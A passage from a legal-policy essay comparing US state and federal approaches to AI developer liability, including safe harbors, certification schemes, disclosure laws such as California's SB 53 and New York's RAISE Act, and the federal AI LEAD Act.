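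In 2018 Ohio gave companies an affirmative defense against these suits. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company has the defense if it creates, maintains and complies with a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. The listed frameworks include NIST's cybersecurity framework and the ISO 27000 standards. Hospitals and banks can instead follow the federal security rules that already apply to them. A small firm's program can be more modest than a large one's. The required scale depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools, which are much the same factors as in Hand's formula.

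In *Sub. S.B. 220*, the official analysis of the act, Weisbrodt (2018) explained that the defendant must prove the defense. The legislature meant it as an incentive, not a minimum standard, so a company that ignores the frameworks is in the same legal position as before the act.

The defense has some large gaps. It covers only tort claims, and it does not end a case early, because the company has to prove facts about its program, as the law firm Cooley's *Ohio enacts liability safe harbor for entities that maintain specified cybersecurity programs* points out. Plaintiffs can also sue for breach of contract, or sue in another state's courts under that state's law, according to Mondaq's *Ohio law offers safe harbor to companies meeting cyber standards* (2019).

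Suppose a chain of dental clinics adopts a good program that tells staff to install security updates within 30 days. A hacker gets in through a server that nobody has updated for seven months. The chain did not comply with its own program, so it loses the defense. If the hacker had used a flaw that nobody knew about, the defense would probably hold, but the chain would probably not have been negligent anyway. The defense matters most when a company has followed its framework but a careful company would have done more.

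The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that Ohio's legislature expected the act to discourage some suits and help courts dispose of others faster. There seem to be no published rulings that apply the defense, so it is hard to know how strictly a court would read "reasonably conforms".

Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) surveys the different rewards that other states offer. Utah and Iowa have defenses much like Ohio's. Connecticut protects companies that follow a framework from punitive damages only, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, and Texas does the same for companies with fewer than 250 employees. Tennessee and Nebraska bar class actions over security failures unless the company was at least grossly negligent, and they do not require it to have a security program. Oklahoma's defense, in force since January 2026, requires a company to use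 "reasonable safeguards" and give notice of the breach, so the company has to prove that it took roughly the care it is accused of not taking.

### SB 813 and private certification

California State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally offered defendants much more protection than Ohio did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which the state attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a model was certified when it injured someone, a defendant would have had an affirmative defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct.

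The certifiers were supposed to confirm that developers took "heightened care", which suggests a higher standard than negligence law requires. In exchange, developers would have received protection from suits. But a victim could not have asked a court whether a developer had met that standard, because the developer had to prove only that the certificate existed. The committee's analysis called this "near total immunity".

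The defense also covered anyone who used a certified model. The analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems, and sends its cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from either the company or the developer. The state could have revoked the certifier's designation, but that would not have helped the family.

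The state would have had little control over the certifiers. The attorney general could not have changed a certifier's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier and expected only a handful of others to qualify.

Trial lawyers and children's advocates opposed the bill because it would have left victims without compensation. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, also opposed it, even though their members would have gained the protection. The Chamber thought terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the attorney general's office lacked the expertise to choose certifiers. Both groups objected to shutting the industry out of the certifying organizations. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* was more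 sympathetic, but warned legislators against deciding too early who should certify that companies were making a good-faith effort.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only, and the committee approved the bill 10 to 0. Any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption would have rebutted it. An expert's testimony that the developer's testing was poor would probably have been enough, so the presumption would have added little, as in Colorado.

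The bill still included the presumption in May 2025, when the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarized it, but no longer did by January 2026. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), TechNet then complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was fair, because customers' trust was the only reward left for a company that sought certification.

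### What California's 2026 audit law gives an audited company

CIO Dive reported that Governor Newsom signed a heavily amended SB 813 on September 9, 2026, along with AB 1405, a companion bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls the bill's framework voluntary, and no company has to hire an auditor under it. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations".

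SB 813 gives audited companies almost no legal protection. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", which is nearly the wording SB 1047 used for its four considerations. The provision creates no presumption or defense and does not limit damages. The company can show its audit to the jury, but a court would very likely have allowed that without the law. The plaintiff can also use the audit, and would want to if the auditor had found the flaw and the company had not fixed it.

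*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, describes the amendments that added this sentence to the bill. At that point, the bill would have set up a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems, and the sentence referred to audits under those standards. The legislature later dropped the commission, and the enacted sentence refers instead to "a standard identified under this chapter". The agency would identify standards mainly as part of its work on who qualifies as a verifier. Until it does that work, the sentence may not apply to any audits.

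The law also provides that failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a company liable. A plaintiff would still have to prove carelessness in the usual way.

Industry groups continued to object even without a mandate. In August 2026 the software trade association BSA argued that California risked diverging from international standards.

### The RISE Act: immunity in exchange for disclosure

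Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a federal bill on June 12, 2025 that would protect developers who publish enough about their products. The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, applies when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or engineer, uses an AI product to serve a client. The developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors if it met these conditions:

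- Before release, it published a model card, which describes the product's training data, testing, intended uses and limitations.
- It also published the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including those that users normally cannot see.
- It gave professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and the ways it can fail.

A developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new way the product can fail. If it missed that deadline, it would lose the immunity only if the delay caused the harm.

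The immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It would override state law, so a patient could not avoid it by suing in state court.

Senator Cynthia Lummis said her AI bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" because developers must disclose how their models work and professionals remain responsible for the advice they give (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). This makes sense when a professional can check the software's answer, as a lawyer can by looking up a case it cites.

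Immunity for the developer makes less sense when the professional cannot check the software's output. Suppose software reads a scan and misses a tumor that no careful radiologist would have seen either. The radiologist was not negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient bears the loss even if the developer tested the software badly. The immunity also blocks claims by people who are not the professional's clients. If an engineer relied on an AI tool that miscalculated a load and a footbridge collapsed, the people underneath could not sue the developer.

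The bill's definition of an error includes output that is false or incomplete in a way that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". The immunity would therefore cover the harms that developers most clearly have a duty to prevent under negligence law.

The bill does not require good testing. A model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, but this applies to how well the card describes the product, so an accurate account of weak tests might be enough. As under Colorado's 2026 law, a developer that looks for fewer problems has less to disclose. But the required disclosures are unusually detailed, and professionals could read the card and refuse to buy a poorly tested product.

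Lummis introduced the bill without cosponsors. It was in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, and PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still there. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### Illinois's SB 3444: immunity for the worst harms

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The article also reports that critics found the bill unusually permissive.

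The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would limit liability for "critical harm", which it defines differently from SB 1047. The term covers the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must be caused by either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

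A developer would not be liable for such harm, even if it was careless, as long as it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on its test results at release.

The protocol would need only a "high-level summary" of how the developer tests for severe risks, limits them and protects its model's weights. A protocol too weak to comply with SB 1047 could still earn the developer immunity if it covered the listed topics. The developer would have to follow the protocol only before release, so it could later neglect the monitoring it had promised and still be immune, unless the neglect was reckless.

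Even these conditions would not apply to a new model if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill does not require the models to do well in that evaluation.

The threshold of 100 victims strangely protects a careless developer from negligence suits only when its model does more harm. If the model seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue for negligence, but if it injured 100 and the harm met the rest of the definition, none of them could.

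SB 3444 would remove liability altogether for a $1 billion loss, which the largest developers could pay. Developers can argue that nobody can insure against an unlimited catastrophe, but that argument supports capping damages at a very high figure rather than eliminating liability.

Illinois's SB3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, after repeated extensions of its committee deadline (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). It apparently has not moved since, and it will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027. Illinois instead enacted a law that requires annual outside audits, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported, according to the Daily Herald.

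### One developer under each device

Suppose a company sells software that calculates drug doses for hospital doctors. It follows a recognized framework for managing AI risks, publishes its documents, and holds a certificate wherever the law offers one. The framework requires testing on realistic patient records but lets the company choose them, and the company uses only adults' records. When a hospital records a child's weight in pounds, the software sometimes reads the number as kilograms. A $20,000 test on children's records would have revealed the fault. A doctor follows the software's advice, and a child gets more than twice the right dose and suffers permanent kidney damage.

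In an ordinary negligence suit, the child's family would probably win, because the test was cheap, the injury was severe, and hospitals could be expected to treat children. The table shows how each legal device would change the suit, assuming that a law like Ohio's covered AI as well as data breaches.

| Device | What the company must prove | What the family must prove | Probable winner |
|---|---|---|---|
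| Factor to weigh (California's 2026 law) | Nothing, but it can show the jury an audit | Carelessness and causation | Family |
| Rebuttable presumption (SB 813, April 2025) | It had a certificate | Carelessness and causation | Family |
| Affirmative defense for following a framework (Ohio) | Its program reasonably conformed to the framework, and it followed the program | Carelessness and causation | Company, narrowly |
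| Affirmative defense for certification (SB 813, March 2025) | It had a certificate at the time of the injury | Intentional misconduct | Company |
| Immunity for disclosure (RISE Act) | It published the required documents and kept them up to date | Recklessness or willful misconduct | Company |
| Immunity for critical harm (SB 3444) | Nothing, because one injury is below the threshold | Carelessness and causation | Family |

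The presumption would not save the company, because the family's expert could rebut it by describing the missing test.

The suit under a law like Ohio's would be the closest. The family would argue that a program for testing a dosing tool does not "reasonably" conform to the framework if it leaves out children. The company would answer that the framework let it choose which records to use. The company probably has the better argument because AI frameworks are so flexible. But it has the burden of proof, so the family would win if the jury found the two sides equally convincing.

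Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 specifies who must prove recklessness. Courts might require the company to disprove it as a condition of immunity, but in practice the family would need some evidence of it. An e-mail in which an engineer warned managers about pounds and kilograms could be enough. If nobody at the company had considered the problem, the family would probably lose.

The family's chance of being paid also depends on whom else it can sue. Under the RISE Act, it could still sue the doctor, who was probably careless not to notice a dose more than twice the right size. Under SB 813 as it stood in March 2025, the doctor and the hospital could also have relied on the software's certificate, and the family might have received nothing.

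SB 3444 would matter only if the facts were much worse. Suppose the company had built a frontier model that set doses in dozens of hospitals without a doctor's involvement, and the model seriously injured 150 children by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The company would then be immune unless it had been reckless, even though it had made the same mistake.

### Certainty and better practice

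The main argument for safe harbors is that companies will do more to earn a definite reward than to avoid a vague threat. A small company may ignore a lawsuit that seems unlikely, but adopt a framework if its lawyer can promise that it will help in court. Fathom argued that private verifiers could also update their standards as the technology changed, and compared them to the bodies that set accounting rules. A group of academics and other AI experts who supported SB 813 wrote that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate it.

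The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued persuasively that if a certifier's standards are strong, a court can already treat compliance as evidence of care. It added that a complete defense changes the result mainly when the standards are too weak, which is when victims most need to sue. But this argument leaves out litigation costs, which a safe harbor can reduce for a careful company.

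The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis also warned of a race to the bottom. Certifiers competing for developers' business have a reason to require less of them. A certified developer would then have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required.

A safe harbor can reduce total harm even if it leads careful companies to do less. Suppose 100 companies sell AI tools to clinics. Seventy test very little, and each causes an average of $500,000 of harm a year. The other 30 test thoroughly, and each causes $100,000. The total is $38 million a year. The state then offers complete protection to companies that follow a framework, and all 100 do exactly what it requires, which brings the harm to $200,000 per company. The careful companies now cause twice as much harm, but the total falls to $20 million.

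Victims as a group may be better off under the safe harbor, even though none of them can sue. Suppose that victims of the careless companies used to recover their losses in one case out of ten, while victims of the careful companies recovered nothing. Victims of both groups together would have received $3.5 million and borne $34.5 million themselves, compared with the $20 million they bear under the safe harbor. They would be worse off only if victims of the careless companies had been recovering more than about half of their losses.

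This reasoning fits Ohio's law fairly well, because thousands of ordinary businesses hold personal data and many have poor security. It fits frontier AI badly, because if all five companies in a market already test more than a framework requires, a safe harbor cannot improve their testing and gives them a reason to cut back. SB 3444 offered its protection to companies of this kind.

### Weak standards and unpaid victims

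Safe harbors can also protect companies that follow outdated advice. Ohio partly deals with this by giving companies one year to catch up after the publisher of a framework revises it. A year is reasonable for password rules but long for AI, and it does not start until the publisher acts. A court applying negligence law could expect a developer to respond to a newly discovered danger within weeks.

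SB 813's private certifiers might have moved faster, but few people were qualified to do the work. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the current AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". A certificate is a poor reason to take away a victim's claim when the profession issuing it barely exists.

California's final law is more sensible in this respect. It sets up a process for choosing competent verifiers and bars them from accepting fees that depend on an assessment's result, but it doesn't yet give their work much legal effect. If the audits prove good, the legislature can add a presumption or a defense later. But few companies may volunteer for an audit that offers them little in return and could be used against them.

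Connecticut's approach to data security, if applied to AI, would compensate victims and still reward companies for compliance. The dosing company would have to pay for the child's treatment and other losses, but not punitive damages. This reward is smaller than it sounds, because courts seldom award punitive damages against a company that was merely careless.

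## Frontier AI laws that replaced the duty with disclosure

The year after the veto, Senator Wiener proposed SB 53, which omitted the duty of care. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety protocol, follow it and report serious incidents, but it sets no standard for how good the protocol must be. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety protocols, and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

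### What SB 53 requires

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Its main obligations fall on "large frontier developers", which are developers of such models that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Their protocol, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, must describe how they approach ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased weights from theft.

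The protocol must cover only "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

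When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and does not have to show that anyone was harmed. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish some basic facts about their models, but the penalty section applies only to large developers. The chapter does not authorize the attorney general to seek an injunction, though California's general law against unlawful business practices might.

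SB 53 comes closest to a reasonable-care test in its rule on developers' statements. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law excuses a statement made in good faith that was "reasonable under the circumstances". No provision requires developers to take similar care in reducing the risk itself.

The legislature acknowledged the gap in one of its findings, writing that it intends to create more transparency, but that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings explain why legislators passed a law and impose no obligations.

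### Why Wiener left the duty out

SB 53 never contained a duty of care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* describes an early version that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Wiener added the safety protocol in July 2025, after the governor's experts published their report.

Newsom appointed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models after vetoing SB 1047. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends "trust but verify" and takes no position on any particular bill. The group lists Mark Geistfeld, a leading scholar of AI and tort law, among the draft's reviewers.

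Wiener's choice to replace the duty with disclosure is hard to attribute to the experts. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, quotes their report at length, and none of the quoted passages rejects a duty of care. In them, the experts call transparency valuable but "not sufficient" and outside risk assessment "essential". They also suggest that companies with verified disclosures might face less liability than they would under "purely reactive litigation", an argument that assumes injured people can still sue.

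Politics explains more of the shift to disclosure. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener ended one message announcing the July amendments with "No liability". Liability had been the opponents' loudest complaint in 2024. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that once liability was removed, they complained about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic, which had only cautiously favored SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 and praised it for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

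That is an odd description of SB 1047's central duty, which prescribed no technique at all. It fits the shutdown requirement better.

Critics still complained that the bill was vague, even without the duty. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the committee that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's main definitions "vague and contradictory".

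The bill then became weaker in most respects. A second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for September 11, lists many concessions to opponents. The table compares the law with the July bill, including the changes the committee agreed with Wiener.

| | July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| What the protocol must contain | Practices "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
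| Following the protocol | Implement it | Implement it and comply with it |
| Explanation at release | Reasons for releasing the model and limits of the tests | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
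| Largest fine | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that endanger people | $1 million |
| Time to cure a minor first violation | 30 days | None |

The first two rows show related changes. The final text states more clearly that developers must keep their promises, but it also lets them promise less.

### New York enacts a ban and then repeals it

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose rule was much closer to SB 1047's. A large developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the bill would bar some releases but, like SB 53, departed from SB 1047 on developers' liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put RAISE's fines at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

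Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, she signed the text legislators had passed in return for their promise to change it in January. The signed version therefore still had the ban. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) described the promised changes, which included lower penalties, a $500 million revenue threshold and an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

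Hochul signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite repealed the original act's entire article and replaced it with a new one, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that much of the new wording came from California.

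The ban does not seem to have survived. The New York State Senate lists the new article's ten section headings, and none refers to a limit on releasing models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares a federal proposal with the three state laws, mentions no such ban among their requirements.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which MultiState counts among the provisions that survived the negotiations. It also copied a finding from California, whose legislature wanted more transparency but thought that safety would depend partly on due care. New York changed the "but" to "and." California's wording makes it clearer that disclosure will not be enough, though neither version imposes a duty.

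The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York opened a registration portal for developers on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Illinois adds an audit

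Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, follows the same pattern but also requires large developers to hire outside auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law does not create a system for licensing those auditors.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 2027 |
| Implement and publish a safety protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
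| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership and business details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for a repeat violation |

The audits that California dropped would have checked whether a developer had substantially complied with its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough for anyone to tell. An auditor could have answered both questions without considering whether the protocol was adequate, so a developer that followed a clear but weak protocol would have received a good report.

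### Keeping a promise and taking care

Suppose two large developers, Alder and Birch, release equally powerful models in California. In its protocol, Alder promises eight weeks of testing by outside biologists, including tests on a copy of the model with its refusals removed. When a competitor announces a launch, Alder releases its model after seven weeks of testing. Birch promises in its protocol to do whatever biological testing its staff consider appropriate, and they decide on four days.

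Alder has violated SB 53 and could owe up to $1 million, but Birch probably has not. The attorney general could argue that Birch's protocol is too thin to count as a "compliant document", or that Birch misled people about its safeguards. But Birch did describe its approach, and the September committee analysis says the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

A court applying reasonable care would probably reach the opposite results. Seven weeks of expert testing may well be enough, and the missing week matters only if the reduction in risk would have outweighed the burden of more testing. Four days of testing is very hard to defend for a model that might help somebody make a pathogen. Both companies would have violated SB 1047, because it required developers to have adequate protocols and follow them.

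The law also affects what companies write. Alder's lawyers will advise it to promise less next year, because only specific promises create a risk of fines. SB 53 does not require an adequate protocol, so what mainly discourages weak promises is the embarrassment of having customers, journalists and competitors read them.

Industry groups raised a better objection to holding developers to their own protocols. The Chamber's coalition argued in July that a developer should not have to use a safeguard merely because its protocol mentions it, if a more effective one has become available. If Alder had replaced two weeks of its promised testing with a new method that finds twice as many dangers, it would have departed from its protocol while taking more care.

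SB 53 deals with this by letting developers change their protocols. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. But this also lets a developer lower its standards. Alder could apparently cut its testing from eight weeks to two on a Monday, release its model that Thursday, and publish its reasons the following month. Even a weak justification, such as "Our competitors test for two weeks," would count.

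The fine is too small to change many decisions of this kind. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that SB 53 treats as large, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been a hundred times as high, although the state would first have had to show harm or an imminent risk.

SB 53 is much easier to enforce, however. To win against Alder, the attorney general needs the protocol and the testing records. Nobody has to estimate the probability of an attack or decide how much risk is acceptable. Alder would also struggle to argue that the requirement was unclear, because it wrote the rule itself.

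### The published protocol in a negligence suit

Wiener's "No liability" is true only of SB 53 itself. The act makes its obligations "cumulative" with those under other laws and does not limit existing rights or remedies. If Birch's model helps somebody release a pathogen, the victims can still sue Birch for negligence. The act gives Birch no presumption of care, affirmative defense or safe harbor for following its protocol.

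New York's new article has a section headed "Duties and obligations", the words that open California's clause, and the section probably has the same effect as that clause. Illinois courts generally require clear language from a legislature before concluding that it has abolished a common-law claim. SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill that would give developers immunity for the worst harms, has not passed.

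A published protocol could be useful evidence in such a suit. Courts generally let a plaintiff show that a company broke its own safety rules, but do not treat the breach as proof of carelessness, because that would discourage companies from setting themselves high standards. A victim of Alder's model could tell the jury about the missing week of testing, but would also have to show that the extra week would probably have revealed the danger.

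The victim might also argue negligence per se, because SB 53 requires a developer to follow its protocol and Alder violated that requirement by stopping early. SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek civil penalties, but unlike Colorado's 2024 Act, it does not forbid using a violation this way.

This argument would not succeed easily. The doctrine covers only the kind of injury a statute is meant to prevent, and Alder could answer that the legislature's stated aim was transparency, so the act protects access to information, not physical safety. Alder could add that legal standards of conduct are set by legislatures and authorized agencies, and that it is neither. A judge may also hesitate to punish a company that promised eight weeks more readily than one that made no promise.

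Birch's victims would rely on Alder's protocol instead. It shows that outside testing on a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests is practical, and that a competitor thought it worth doing. The few tugs with working radios provided similar evidence in *The T.J. Hooper*. The legislature's findings also help the victims by describing safety protocols as an industry best practice. A plaintiff could cite that finding even against a developer too small to need a protocol under the act. A plaintiff could also cite the finding on due care to show that legislators never meant disclosure to be enough.

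SB 53 also preserves some evidence that the public cannot see. A developer may redact its documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years, so a court could order the developer to produce it. The act also exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that exemption does not by its terms protect the developer's own copies in a lawsuit.

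The protocols will be far less useful in lawsuits like those over chatbots and suicide. They have to cover only catastrophic risks, so a developer can comply without mentioning users in crisis.

### A first step or a substitute

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute examines the three laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The speed of change is a better argument against a statutory list of tests than against a duty of reasonable care.

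A stronger argument for disclosure is that outsiders know little about what AI developers do. A court cannot sensibly decide how much testing is reasonable until someone can see how much developers already do. The governor's experts compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. They also thought that requiring companies to disclose their practices and have them verified would expose those with inadequate practices. Anthropic said that without a law, competition could push developers to scale back their existing safety and disclosure programs.

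Critics argue that California settled for too little. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave critics one of their best arguments in July, when it compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams and concluded that the bill's goals required outside verification. By September, the bill no longer required audits.

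SB 53's lack of any limit on release is a bigger loss. A developer could publish a report that its model poses a catastrophic risk, release the model the same day, and still comply with SB 53 if its protocol allowed this. The original text of the July bill provided for this case by requiring a developer to explain its reasoning if a release "would pose a catastrophic risk". SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop such a release.

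The critics are therefore right that, with SB 53, the state gave up most of its power to act on a developer's bad judgment before anyone is hurt. But developers still owe reasonable care under the common law, and the disclosures should make that duty easier to enforce. The duty has the same gaps as before, notably when a criminal misuses a model.

New York could restore some of the substance by regulation, since the amended act includes rulemaking authority. Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The July version of SB 53 required them only to disclose whether they could, and the enacted law does not mention shutdown.

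## Federal proposals for a duty of care

Members of Congress took up the duty of care as state legislators were abandoning it. Two senators proposed writing it into product liability law, and another proposed that chatbot companies owe it to their users. In September 2026, Senate leaders discussed letting the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were meeting it. Congress has enacted none of these proposals.

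### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on September 29, 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and give people a federal right to sue over harm the systems cause. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act Section-by-Section Summary* lists four kinds of claim against developers: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. The first two depend on reasonable care. In a design claim, a developer would be liable if it "failed to exercise reasonable care with respect to the design" of a system and this caused the plaintiff's harm.

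The bill defines harm much more broadly than negligence law does. Its definition includes financial and reputational injury and some emotional distress, as well as physical injury and property damage. In Ramakrishnan's example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer, the consumer has no negligence claim today but could sue under this bill. The bill also has no size threshold. It defines an AI system to include any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to help make predictions or recommendations, which might cover a spam filter.

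The U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue, but businesses apparently could not. The findings and the headings of the liability sections mention harm to businesses, but the section on who may sue does not list them. If an AI agent wiped a bakery's records, the baker might have a claim as an individual, but an incorporated bakery probably would not.

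Under the bill, no agency would define reasonable care, so courts would do so case by case. This general duty would cover anything that specific safety rules leave out. If a product violates an applicable safety statute or regulation, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses, and the developer would have none of the excuses that California allows under negligence per se. The court may count compliance in the developer's favor but can still find a defect.

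A plaintiff who claims careless design would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". In a case about a chatbot and a suicidal teenager, the alternative might be a chatbot that ends conversations about suicide, which the plaintiffs in *Shamblin* say OpenAI could have built. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody designed the behavior, because the bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design. The developer could still argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

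The last of the four claims does not require carelessness, which makes the duty of care less important. A developer would be strictly liable for harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to use, even if it had "exercised all possible care". The company in the earlier example, which tested its model for four months and missed a flaw that a graduate student later found, would probably win a suit over careless design but could lose one over a defective product. Plaintiffs' lawyers would also have good reason to rely on the strict claim because the requirement to show an alternative design does not expressly apply to it.

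Courts could bring the bill's standard closer to negligence, because they often decide whether a product is unreasonably dangerous by weighing its risks against the cost of making it safer, which is close to Hand's comparison. But the sponsors chose wording under which a careful developer can still lose a case, so the bill is not a negligence law.

The bill might also settle whether developers are responsible when other people misuse their models. Plaintiffs would have to prove carelessness, causation and harm, but the bill does not list duty as a separate element, and the strict liability claim expressly covers foreseeable misuse. A developer could still argue that the person who misused the model, not the model itself, was the legal cause of the injury.

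The bill would make a developer liable only to someone who proves harm, so an attorney general probably could not sue over a badly tested model that had not yet hurt anyone. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general bring such a suit. The federal bill would also apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier conduct. Applying it to past conduct is easier to defend for physical injuries, where developers already owed reasonable care, than for financial losses, where they mostly did not.

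The AI LEAD Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. So will the RISE Act, which would give developers immunity in exchange for disclosure.

### Blackburn's duty to users

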